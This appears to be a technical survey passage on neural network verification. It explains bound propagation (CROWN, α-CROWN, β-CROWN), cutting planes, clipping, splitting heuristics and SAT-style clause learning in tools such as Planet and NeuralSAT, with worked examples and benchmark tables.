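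1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs a.
2. Replace each a by a linear expression in z, the neuron's input. This is z for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. For an unstable neuron with a positive weight, use a line below the ReLU, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. If the weight is negative, use the sloping upper side of the triangle.
3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
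4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. Then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression smallest.

Step 2 can only lower the expression and step 3 leaves its value unchanged, so the final number is a valid lower bound. The triangles require bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, which CROWN finds by applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn, starting with the first layer. Collecting terms makes the bounds tighter than those from interval arithmetic, because contributions that depend on the same input can partly cancel.

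Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a small network that shows the method at work. Its inputs are x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and it computes:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Here z₁ lies between −2 and 22 and z₂ between −13 and 5, so both neurons are unstable. The first has a positive weight in f and gets the lower line, with α = 1 for now. The second has a negative weight and gets the upper line, 5(z₂ + 13)/18. Substituting both gives:

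f ≥ z₁ − 5(z₂ + 13)/18 = −(7/18)x₁ − (121/18)x₂ + 13/3

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where it equals −19/6, or about −3.17. The true minimum of f is −1, at the same point.

The slope α can take any value between 0 and 1, because the line αz then never rises above the ReLU: αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. In the example, α = 0 would give a lower bound of −5, much worse than −3.17. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so α-CROWN, an extension from 2021, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to maximise the lower bound. This resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed.

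### A multiplier for each split

Plain CROWN has a serious weakness inside a search tree because it uses only part of the information from a split. Splitting a neuron makes its ReLU linear, which CROWN can use. The split also adds a constraint, such as z₁ ≤ 0, that rules out part of the input box, but CROWN still searches the whole box in step 4.

Suppose the verifier must prove that f > −2 for the network above. The root bound of −3.17 is too low, so the verifier splits on z₁. In the inactive branch, the first neuron outputs 0, which leaves only the second neuron's upper line in the bound. CROWN's bound is now −5, worse than at the root. It comes from the point (2, −2), which is outside the branch because z₁ is 22 there.

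β-CROWN brings the missing constraint into the bound through a multiplier β. A smaller problem shows the idea: maximise x₁ + 2x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Ignoring the constraint gives an upper bound of 3, at (1, 1). Now subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the objective, for some β ≥ 0. At every point that satisfies the constraint, this subtracts a number that is zero or negative, so the objective can only rise. The maximum of the new expression over the whole box is therefore a valid upper bound on the original problem:

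(1 − β)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂ ≤ |1 − β| + |2 − β|

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At β = 1 the bound is 1, the true maximum, which is attained at (−1, 1). At β = 4 the bound is still valid but too loose to be useful. Because the bound holds even when β is not the best value, the verifier can stop adjusting β after a few steps and still give a valid result. The bound also holds for any α between 0 and 1.

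β-CROWN makes this change during the backward pass through a network. When it reaches the layer of a split neuron, it adds βz to the expression for an inactive neuron, or subtracts βz for an active one, and then continues towards the input. Each split neuron has its own multiplier. In the inactive branch above, the best value is β = 25/18, which raises the bound from −5 to about −2.78. This is still too low to prove that f stays above −2.

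Wang and colleagues proved that, with the bounds on the hidden neurons held fixed and the best α and β, β-CROWN's bound equals the optimum of the linear program. In practice, gradient ascent stops early, so the bound is looser by whatever the last few steps would have gained.

The multipliers also make the search complete. Some combinations of phases are contradictory, and CROWN alone cannot detect this, so a verifier built on it needs a linear-programming solver as a fallback. Optimizing β detects the contradiction through the bound itself. If the constraint in the small problem were x₁ + x₂ ≤ −3, which no point in the box satisfies, the upper bound would be |1 − β| + |2 − β| − 3β. This falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the subproblem is empty.

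Stopping the optimisation early is harmless, but rounding may not be. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as running in either 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, compared with sixteen in Reluplex.

### Thousands of subproblems at once

Every subproblem of a query has the same weights. Only the bounds, slopes, multipliers and list of splits differ, so the verifier can stack these numbers for many subproblems and run one backward pass on all of them. For the Wide network, which has 6,244 ReLUs, two bounds, a slope and a multiplier per neuron take about 100 kilobytes per subproblem in 32-bit precision. Ten thousand subproblems therefore need about a gigabyte, not counting working memory. A high-end GPU has 24 gigabytes or more.

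The results on Base show how much this changes the search. In the table, BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron to split, and Fast-and-Complete is an earlier GPU verifier that uses CROWN without the split constraints.

| Verifier | Average seconds | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs with BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
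| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, the rate rose from one subproblem every two seconds to more than 2,000 a second. That ratio is approximate because Wang and colleagues took the older results from earlier publications, which used different hardware. The drop in timeouts, from 49% to 2% on Wide and from 39% to none on Deep, is more useful. Most queries were far easier than the averages suggest, since β-CROWN solved over 90% of them within ten seconds.

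The developers' description in the 2026 competition report says that α,β-CROWN still uses an integer-programming solver on smaller networks, and that α-CROWN supplies the bounds on the hidden neurons.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Solving the same linear program faster cannot give a better bound than its optimum. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to any method that relaxes each neuron separately, including CROWN. At best, such a method matches the linear program built from triangles, using the tightest bounds that such programs can give for every hidden neuron. The researchers computed this optimum for a range of image classifiers and found that it closed little of the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks had failed to disprove.

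The same barrier applies to the two-neuron network in the first section, where no choice of slopes could lower the root bound of 3 without a split.

Splitting is one way past the barrier, since each split removes a triangle, and with fast bounds it proved a better use of computing time than elaborate relaxations. Wang and colleagues measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness. On a network for handwritten digits, CROWN without splitting reached 1.0%. PRIMA, which relaxes neurons in groups, reached 44.5%. A method based on semidefinite programming, which is more powerful than linear programming but much slower, reached 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN with splitting reached 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. Attacks put the upper limit at 76.5%, so at most 6 percentage points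 were left to gain. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN reached only 46.5% against an upper limit of 65.0%, leaving 18.5% of the images undecided.

### Cutting planes

Another way past the barrier is to add constraints that involve several neurons. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the two-neuron network, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 is a cut.

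GCP-CROWN (2022) extends the backward pass to cuts. Each cut gets its own multiplier, which works as β does for a split, so any non-negative value again gives a valid bound. Integer-programming solvers routinely generate cuts in their own searches, and in their experiments Zhou and colleagues took theirs from the commercial solver CPLEX.

BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already closed. Let sᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the search has closed the subproblem in which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, no counterexample can have s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. The cut s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0, the linear counterpart of a conflict clause, excludes exactly this combination and can tighten bounds elsewhere in the tree.

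### Clipping

Cuts and multipliers improve the final bound, but the bounds on the hidden neurons usually stay as they were at the root. β-CROWN could in theory optimise those as well. Zhou and colleagues explain that existing implementations don't, because a network has so many hidden neurons that updating all their bounds takes more computation than the improvement justifies. The triangles deep in the tree are then as wide as those at the root, except for neurons the verifier has split.

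Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, updates the neuron bounds with little computation. CROWN has already produced linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the inputs, so a split such as z₁ ≤ 0 translates into a linear constraint on the inputs. The method uses this constraint in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point in it satisfying the constraint, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over the smaller box. Complete clipping computes the best bound on a chosen neuron over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of a single multiplier, so the method can find the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the result may fall slightly short of the optimum.

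In the branch that β could not close, the constraint is x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1, and since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. Over this smaller box, the upper bound on z₂ falls from 5 to −2.71. Complete clipping gives −3, the exact value. Both bounds are negative, so the second neuron is also inactive, f is 0 throughout the branch, and the verifier can discard it.

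To compare the cost with that of a linear-programming solver, the researchers ran Gurobi inside the same search on one aircraft query. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy. (One of their tables gives these as times per call. Over the 30 million calls it mentions, Gurobi would then have needed more than two years, so the figures must refer to rounds of many calls.)

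The headline result is a 96% cut in the number of subproblems. It comes from lsnc, a set of queries about controllers, on which the verifier splits the input box and not the phases:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 | 169 |
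| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 2,846 |

The time saved on lsnc was only 27%, because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time, and relaxed clipping was the better choice. Clipping made the most difference on two queries about the stability of a simulated quadrotor, each with a limit of three days. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN timed out on both. With complete clipping, it proved one in 22 hours and the other in 29, after more than a billion subproblems each. A search that long is feasible only because the controller has few inputs and each bound takes little compute.

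On image classifiers, where the verifier splits phases, the gains are smaller and vary more. Each cell below gives the verified accuracy, then the average number of subproblems per verified image.

| Networks | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 47.0%; 7,256 | 51.0%; 5,758 | 49.0%; 4,951 | 51.5%; 2,678 | 65.0% |
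| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | 66.7%; 30,950 | 83.3%; 12,730 | 73.3%; 20,191 | 90.0%; 14,033 | 96.7% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 83.3%; 2,106 | 87.5%; 5,429 | 86.1%; 478 | 88.9%; 2,643 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%; 1,536 | 60.5%; 770 | 63.0%; 153 | 65.5%; 122 | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%; 831 | 69.0%; 498 | 70.0%; 188 | 72.0%; 118 | 78.5% |

Proving harder images raises a method's average subproblem count, which probably explains why the count on oval22 rises slightly when clipping is added to BICCOS. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes and larger networks, successful proofs with both techniques take little more than a hundred subproblems on average. The verifier seems to succeed on these networks mainly when the first bounds are already nearly tight enough for a proof.

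Clipping every neuron is also not worthwhile. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the 20 most promising neurons per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and added almost no time. Clipping every neuron reduced it to 1,882 but nearly doubled the average time, from 4.2 to 8.2 seconds.

### Choosing the next neuron

The splitting rule affects the size of the tree as much as the bounds do. BaBSR makes a quick but crude estimate of how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the output bound. The main part of its score is the triangle's largest overshoot multiplied by the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass, so a neuron with a large overshoot scores low if the output hardly depends on it.

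FSB (filtered smart branching) uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons. It then splits on each candidate, bounds both resulting subproblems and picks the neuron that improves the bound most. On Base, FSB cut β-CROWN's average number of subproblems by more than half, as the table above shows.

#### Looking two splits ahead

FSB examines the effect of one split. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this to two splits in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Since this takes longer, they do it only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice does the most damage, and then return to the ordinary rule. In α,β-CROWN they use it for the first five rounds, with 15 candidates in each round.

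Their scores favour splits that help in both branches, because an uneven split leaves one branch almost as hard as the original problem. In Marabou, for example, a split that settles the phases of p other neurons in one branch and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). Settling nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, while settling five in each scores 2.3.

On six sets of queries in α,β-CROWN, lookahead reduced the average time of proofs that needed splitting by 8% to 22%, calculated from the published times. (The paper's speed-up column gives 15% to 24%, but most of its entries do not match the times beside them.) Lookahead solved only two more instances than FSB. The much larger gain in the paper's abstract, 57% more solved instances, comes from Marabou on one benchmark, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. This gain was sensitive to tuning, since changing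 the lookahead setting from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the number solved from 47 to 36.

#### Learning from the spurious point

Li and colleagues use the point at which the relaxation breaks the property. The verifier can find this point without a solver, because the backward pass ends with a linear function of the inputs, and setting each input to one end of its range minimises that function. If the point is spurious, the verifier looks for the neurons responsible.

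The score is the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass, times the overshoot of the triangle's upper line at that point. Neurons for which the bound uses the lower line score zero, because gradient ascent on α can already improve that line, while only a tighter range for z or a split can improve the upper one. An experiment supported this choice. When the score also counted errors of the lower line, the average number of subproblems on Base rose from 578 to 43,855, over the queries that both versions solved.

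| Network | BaBSR | Spurious point | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| ConvBig (MNIST) | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

These subproblem counts and times are averages. A few difficult queries account for nearly all of the drop from 1,699 to 8 on Deep, where the median was 1 with BaBSR and 0 with the new rule. On Wide, the new rule did better on most queries but much worse on a few, which raised its average. FSB needed the fewest subproblems on all four networks, but it does more work per split, which made it slower on average than the new rule only on Deep.

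#### Learning from earlier queries

Swisa and Katz trained their program on other queries about the same networks. At each node, it receives the bounds and phase of every candidate neuron, the scores from existing rules, and figures such as the current depth. It then chooses a neuron to split and the phase to explore first. When the subtree below a split is finished, the program receives a penalty equal to the number of splits made there divided by the number in a full tree. Training began with demonstrations by existing rules, continued with the program's own choices, and took about two hours.

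The saving of up to 56% was against the weakest of three rules. The fastest, Polarity, favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero. Compared with Polarity, the average time fell by 10% on the aircraft safety properties and 6% on robustness queries, and timeouts fell from 27 to 23 and from 144 to 122, respectively. The solver took slightly more iterations than with Polarity in both cases, so the time saving does not come from fewer steps. Swisa and Katz trained the program separately for each kind of query, and it is an open question whether it would help on image classifiers or on a network it was not trained for.

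### Choosing the next subproblem

In each round, α,β-CROWN takes a batch of open subproblems, splits them and bounds the results. The order in which it takes subproblems hardly matters if the property holds, because the verifier has to close every branch, but the right order can end the search early if a counterexample exists.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this trade-off by comparing α,β-CROWN with Oliva, a verifier that prioritizes the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. On 500 queries about five image classifiers, Oliva found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN (44 against 7) but proved fewer properties (284 against 364). α,β-CROWN normally runs a separate attack before it starts to split, so it has less need to find counterexamples in the tree.

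Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, changes how the verifier moves down a branch. The verifier normally computes a bound after every split, although most of these bounds only confirm that the subproblem is still open. They use the term "verdict boundary" for the first subproblem on a branch that the verifier can discard. If bounds always improved with each split, the verifier could find this boundary by binary search, without computing every bound before it.

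A split never worsens the bounds when the triangles are fixed, but it sometimes does when the slopes are adjustable. On four of the networks, the bound improved or stayed the same at every step on more than 97% of the branches. On a four-layer fully connected network, this was true of only 72% of branches, though most of the reversals were brief.

One version of BMiner doubles the length of its jumps until it reaches a subproblem it can discard, then narrows down the position by repeated halving. The other extrapolates from earlier bounds. If the bound was −10 at the root and −6 after four splits, it has risen by one per split, so the method tries the subproblem ten splits below the root, where the bound should reach zero. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier discards a subproblem only after bounding it, and the other side of every split on the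 way goes back on the list.

Doubling took about 4% less time than α,β-CROWN. Extrapolation took 17% to 29% less time on average and proved 373 properties instead of 364, but in the worst cases it took up to 17% longer. The researchers ran these tests on a machine with eight processor cores and mention no GPU. On a GPU the saving could well be smaller, since the bounds that BMiner skips each take little time when the verifier computes thousands of them together.

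## Planet and NeuralSAT: learning from failed branches

In a branch-and-bound search, many branches can fail for the same reason, but the verifier usually has to bound each one separately. SAT solvers, which decide whether a Boolean formula has a solution, avoid much of this repetition. When a branch fails, they identify the choices that caused the failure and add a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. Planet (Ehlers, 2017) and NeuralSAT (2023) apply this technique to the phases of neurons.

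### What plain backtracking forgets

Suppose a verifier makes neuron 1 active, neuron 5 inactive and neuron 9 active, and the reject test then discards the subproblem. Plain backtracking tries the other phase of neuron 9, later of neuron 5, and finally of neuron 1, without recording why the first branch failed.

Now suppose that neuron 1 was irrelevant to the failure, because no counterexample has neuron 5 inactive and neuron 9 active. In the half of the tree where neuron 1 is inactive, the search may choose the same two phases again and have to compute another bound to find the same contradiction. With twenty irrelevant splits above these two, this could happen about a million times. Back-jumping, which Reluplex uses, skips irrelevant choices when backtracking, but the same contradiction can still recur in other branches.

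Conflict-driven clause learning, which SAT researchers developed in the 1990s, lets a solver learn from failed branches. When a branch fails, the solver stores the negation of the choices that caused the failure as a new clause, called a conflict clause. If those choices were to make neuron 5 inactive and neuron 9 active, the clause is "neuron 5 is active or neuron 9 is inactive". Every counterexample satisfies this clause, so adding it rules none of them out. Whenever the search later makes neuron 5 inactive, unit propagation makes neuron 9 inactive too, without computing a bound.

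Each phase that the solver can leave out of a clause doubles the number of combinations the clause excludes. Ten unstable neurons have 1,024 combinations of phases. A clause that negated all three choices would exclude 128 of them, while the clause about neurons 5 and 9 excludes 256, including the 128 in which neuron 1 is inactive.

The clause also determines how far the solver jumps back. It returns to the second most recent choice in the clause, the one on neuron 5, and erases everything after it.

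### Tracing a contradiction to its causes

A contradiction may involve phases that the solver never chose, because propagation forced them. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, show how to trace these back to actual choices, using four clauses:

- A: neuron 1 inactive, or neuron 2 active
- B: neuron 1 inactive, or neuron 3 active, or neuron 5 active
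- C: neuron 2 inactive, or neuron 4 active
- D: neuron 3 inactive, or neuron 4 inactive

The solver makes neuron 5 inactive in its third choice and neuron 1 active in its sixth. Clause A then forces neuron 2 to be active, clause C forces neuron 4 to be active, and clause B forces neuron 3 to be active. That makes clause D false.

The solver starts from D and removes the forced phases one at a time. To remove each one, it applies resolution to the current clause and the clause that forced the phase. Resolution derives "X or Y" from "p or X" and "not p or Y".

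| Combine with | Resulting clause |
|---|---|
| B, which forced neuron 3 | 1 inactive, or 4 inactive, or 5 active |
| C, which forced neuron 4 | 1 inactive, or 2 inactive, or 5 active |
| A, which forced neuron 2 | 1 inactive, or 5 active |

The last clause contains only neurons whose phases the solver chose. The solver jumps back to its third choice, undoing the fourth and fifth, and the new clause makes neuron 1 inactive.

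### Planet: a relaxation inside a SAT solver

Ehlers built Planet by modifying the SAT solver MiniSat, which chooses phases, propagates clauses and backtracks as it would for any Boolean formula. Before MiniSat chooses another phase, Planet passes the phases fixed so far and the triangle relaxation of the remaining neurons to a linear-programming solver. If the linear program has no solution, Planet gives MiniSat a conflict clause.

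The simplest such clause negates every phase fixed so far. Planet looks for a shorter one using elastic filtering. It adds a slack variable s to each phase constraint so that the constraint can be violated. For example, z ≤ 0 becomes z − s ≤ 0. The linear-programming solver then minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. Planet takes the neuron with the largest slack, sets that slack to 0 to make the constraint strict again, and re-solves the program, repeating these steps until there is no solution. The phases made strict by then contradict each other even without the remaining phases, so only they go into the clause. This requires roughly one extra linear program for each phase in the clause.

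Planet can also learn a clause when the linear program has a solution. It then minimizes the total output of the undecided ReLUs. If they could all be inactive, the minimum would be 0. A minimum above 0 therefore means that at least one of them must be active, given the phases fixed so far, and Planet adds this as a clause.

Ehlers's experiments suggest that the relaxation mattered more than the clauses. They included 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. On the plain encoding, the SMT solver Yices and the commercial solver Gurobi were both too slow to be practical. Once Ehlers added the constraints from Planet's relaxation, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster on most queries. Gurobi could therefore match Planet without the clauses, but they may still have helped Planet, since Gurobi is highly optimised and Planet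 relied on a slower linear-programming solver.

The other test used a handwritten-digit network with 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and have 16 possible phases each. This gives 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations of phases (the paper miscalculates this as 2¹⁶²). For one image of a 3, Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing the pixels away from the border by up to 8% of the colour range each could not make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, it had no answer after four hours, and its log showed that it was learning long clauses. Poor splits may have contributed, since Planet leaves the choice of splits to MiniSat and, as Bunel and colleagues point out, has no heuristic for choosing them.

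Clause learning can also spread a rounding error. If a plain search wrongly rejects a subproblem, it loses the counterexamples in that subproblem, but a clause learned from the same mistake excludes that combination of cases throughout the tree. Planet works in double precision, and its only protection against rounding errors is a fixed margin of 0.0001 when it compares values. Ehlers saw no disagreement between Planet's answers and those of Yices, which uses exact arithmetic.

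### NeuralSAT's search loop

NeuralSAT keeps the structure of a SAT solver but bounds the output with the same software library as α,β-CROWN. It first runs two attacks, in case a counterexample is easy to find, and then repeats these steps:

1. Propagate the clauses, which may force some phases.
2. Check with a linear program whether the fixed phases are compatible with the input region and the property, leaving out the ReLUs that are still undecided. If they are, tighten the input ranges and use bound propagation to bound the output.
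3. If neither check rules out a counterexample, fix the phase of every neuron that the new bounds settle, and choose the next split with FSB.
4. If either check does rule one out, analyse the conflict, store a clause and jump back.

NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time, discarding all its choices and trying a different order of splits while keeping the clauses. In the experiments, it restarted after 300 branches or 50 seconds, at most three times per query.

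Duong and colleagues trace the loop on a small network:

z₁ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, y = −ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1

In this example, x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and the task is to prove that y is never positive. The first upper bound on y is 1, which is too high to prove this, so NeuralSAT tries making neuron 2 inactive. The bound falls to −1, which rules out a positive y in this branch. NeuralSAT treats this as a conflict and learns the clause "neuron 2 is active". Propagation then makes neuron 2 active, which gives a bound of 0.5. This is still too high, but z₁ is at least 0.5, so neuron 1 must be active and needs no split. With both phases known, the linear program has no solution. No choice remains to undo, so NeuralSAT returns UNSAT, meaning that y is never positive. In a search this small, learning the clause has no advantage over plain backtracking.

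### How much the clauses contribute

To test the method on harder problems, Duong and colleagues generated 60 robustness queries on colour-photograph classifiers, leaving out any that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. With a 30-minute limit, NeuralSAT proved 58 of them, compared with 38 without restarts.

They present this 53% gain as a benefit of clause learning with restarts, but both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures only the effect of the restarts. The median number of choices fell by only 9%. They argue that restarting without clauses would amount to changing the random seed and would help little. That may be true, but a bad early split can make the tree much larger, and a new order could avoid that split without any clauses. They did not test a version with restarts and no clauses, which would have shown whether the gain depends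 on the clauses.

α,β-CROWN, which did not use clause learning in this comparison, proved all 60. Its developers had tuned about ten parameters for each set of queries, whereas NeuralSAT ran with the same settings throughout.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuralSAT into a verifier called VeriStable. VeriStable takes up to 4,000 subproblems from the list at once and adds both halves of every split to the list, so it never needs to backtrack. Stabilisation, another addition, selects up to 64 undecided neurons whose bounds are close to 0 and tightens those bounds with Gurobi, which often settles a phase without a split. The researchers tested the additions on 51 hard queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

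| Version | Proved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| with stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| with parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| with parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| with all three | 48 | 330 |

Parallel search and tighter bounds account for most of the improvement, raising the number of proofs from 4 to 38. Restarts add ten more. All six versions learn clauses, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of clause learning either.

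α,β-CROWN proved 40 of the same 51 queries, but the selection put it at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. On the study's four standard query sets, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *NeuralSAT* that the tool finished fourth in the annual competition in 2023 and second in 2024. On the project page, the developers link the 2023 placing to bugs, since fixed, that had produced wrong answers. In 2026 NeuralSAT finished fourth of thirteen, according to Ladner and colleagues. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, now also learns from failed branches, through its BICCOS cuts, but does not have the architecture of a SAT solver.

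### Why a clause may exclude so little

In many Boolean problems, each constraint involves only a few variables, so a contradiction often depends on only a few choices. The bound on a neural network's output, however, adds up contributions from all its neurons. Suppose the bound starts at −2.9, each of ten splits raises it by 0.3, and the verifier can reject the subproblem once the bound is above 0. After all ten splits, the bound is 0.1 and the verifier rejects the subproblem. If any one split were removed, the bound would be −0.2, so the learned clause has to include all ten.

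A clause that negates every choice on a failed branch cannot prune anything else in the same tree, because every other branch differs from the failed one in at least one of those choices and so already satisfies the clause. The clause can help only after a restart, when the search makes its choices in a different order, or in a later query. This may partly explain why NeuralSAT gains so much from restarts.

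On the largest network in the NeuralSAT experiments, which has 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had an average of 16 members. Duong and colleagues point out that a clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of phases. That is one in 65,536 of all the combinations, the same share that an ordinary rejection after 16 splits excludes. Whether the clauses saved any work depends on how many choices beyond 16 the failed branches contained.

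Shortening the clauses also takes computation. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) notes that one earlier approach had to call a linear-programming solver repeatedly, and instead derives shorter clauses from proofs of infeasibility.

Graphics processors further reduce the benefit of learned clauses. When VeriStable bounds thousands of subproblems together, a clause from one of them is learned too late to exclude others in the same round. Each excluded subproblem also saves far less time, because β-CROWN bounds subproblems thousands of times faster than a verifier based on linear programs. A clause can still save considerable time if it prevents a large subtree from growing.

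### Reusing clauses in related queries

Verifiers often answer a series of similar queries about one network. To find the largest safe radius around an image, for instance, a program tries one radius after another, and the verifier normally starts from scratch each time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the clauses from earlier queries.

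A clause learned from one query stays valid for a new query that refines it. This means that both queries concern the same network, the new input region lies inside the old one, and every output that violates the new property also violates the old one. Suppose the new query had a counterexample with a combination of phases that the clause excludes. The same input would lie in the old region and violate the old property, so it would be a counterexample to the old query with the same phases, which the clause rules out.

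Clauses from a search at radius 0.05 are therefore valid at 0.025. Clauses from 0.025 may not be valid at 0.05, because the larger box contains new inputs that may produce the excluded combination and break the property. A binary search both raises and lowers the radius, so the program stores each query's clauses separately and loads only those from larger radii.

The researchers built this into Marabou, alongside the SAT solver CaDiCaL. After each round of bound propagation, CaDiCaL receives the phases fixed so far and checks them against the stored clauses. If it finds a contradiction, Marabou discards the subproblem. Otherwise, CaDiCaL may force further phases. The last column of the table counts both effects.

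| Task | Seconds without reuse | Seconds with reuse | Clauses recorded | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe radius for digit images | 315.6 | 233.5 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input region | 84.1 | 43.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

These are averages per task. For the digit images, the verifier determined the radius in time for 185 of 1,000 inputs, up from 160. The queries in the second row came from a project to prove that a neural controller can dock a spacecraft safely. When a query timed out, the verifier cut the input region in half and reused the clauses from the failed attempt on both halves.

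The clauses had few effects, as expected from their length, because Elsaleh and colleagues record every choice on the failed branch without trying to shorten the list. Surprisingly, fewer than two effects per task nearly halved the time. The contradictions may have appeared near the top of the tree, where each removes a large part of the search. The researchers also added a way to keep the encoded network in memory between queries, which explains some of the saving if only the new version used it.

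A third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For those images, reusing clauses reduced the average set only from 848.5 pixels to 844.2, but the program usually reached small sets sooner.

### Lookahead lemmas

A verifier can learn clauses before any branch fails. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, use a quick bounding method to test every unstable neuron in both phases before the search begins. If one phase is impossible, the other must hold everywhere. If a phase is possible, assuming it may still fix the phases of other neurons, which gives rules such as "if neuron 3 is active, neuron 7 is inactive". Each such rule is a clause with two members and excludes a quarter of all phase combinations.

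The test can also tighten bounds. If another neuron's input lies between −1 and 4 when neuron 3 is active, and between −2 and 3 when neuron 3 is inactive, then that input must lie between −2 and 4 either way, which may be narrower than its original range.

During the search, a SAT solver applies these rules to each subproblem. The rules also help shorten clauses from failed branches. For example, a clause might exclude the combination of neuron 3 active, neuron 7 inactive and neuron 9 active. By the rule above, neuron 7 must be inactive whenever neuron 3 is active, so neuron 7 can be left out of the clause. If the rules alone are not enough, the verifier fixes the phases in the clause one by one, starting with those that tighten the bounds most, and computes new bounds each time. If it reaches a contradiction early, it drops the remaining phases. Whenever the search settles more phases permanently,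 it can repeat the initial tests and may find new rules.

Davis and Wu added the method to versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learned from failed branches. Marabou did this through PICID, and α,β-CROWN through BICCOS. Each cell gives the number without the method, then with it.

| Verifier and queries | Proofs | Average subproblems | Average seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99; 124 | 1,724; 795 | 142.2; 75.6 |
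| Marabou, digits | 102; 137 | 16; 13 | 12.8; 37.7 |
| Marabou, text (SafeNLP) | 242; 266 | 3,983; 2,309 | 42.5; 25.9 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91; 92 | 2,447; 1,583 | 5.1; 4.3 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88; 90 | 4,434; 2,713 | 13.3; 10.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95; 97 | 9,096; 2,652 | 17.9; 16.1 |
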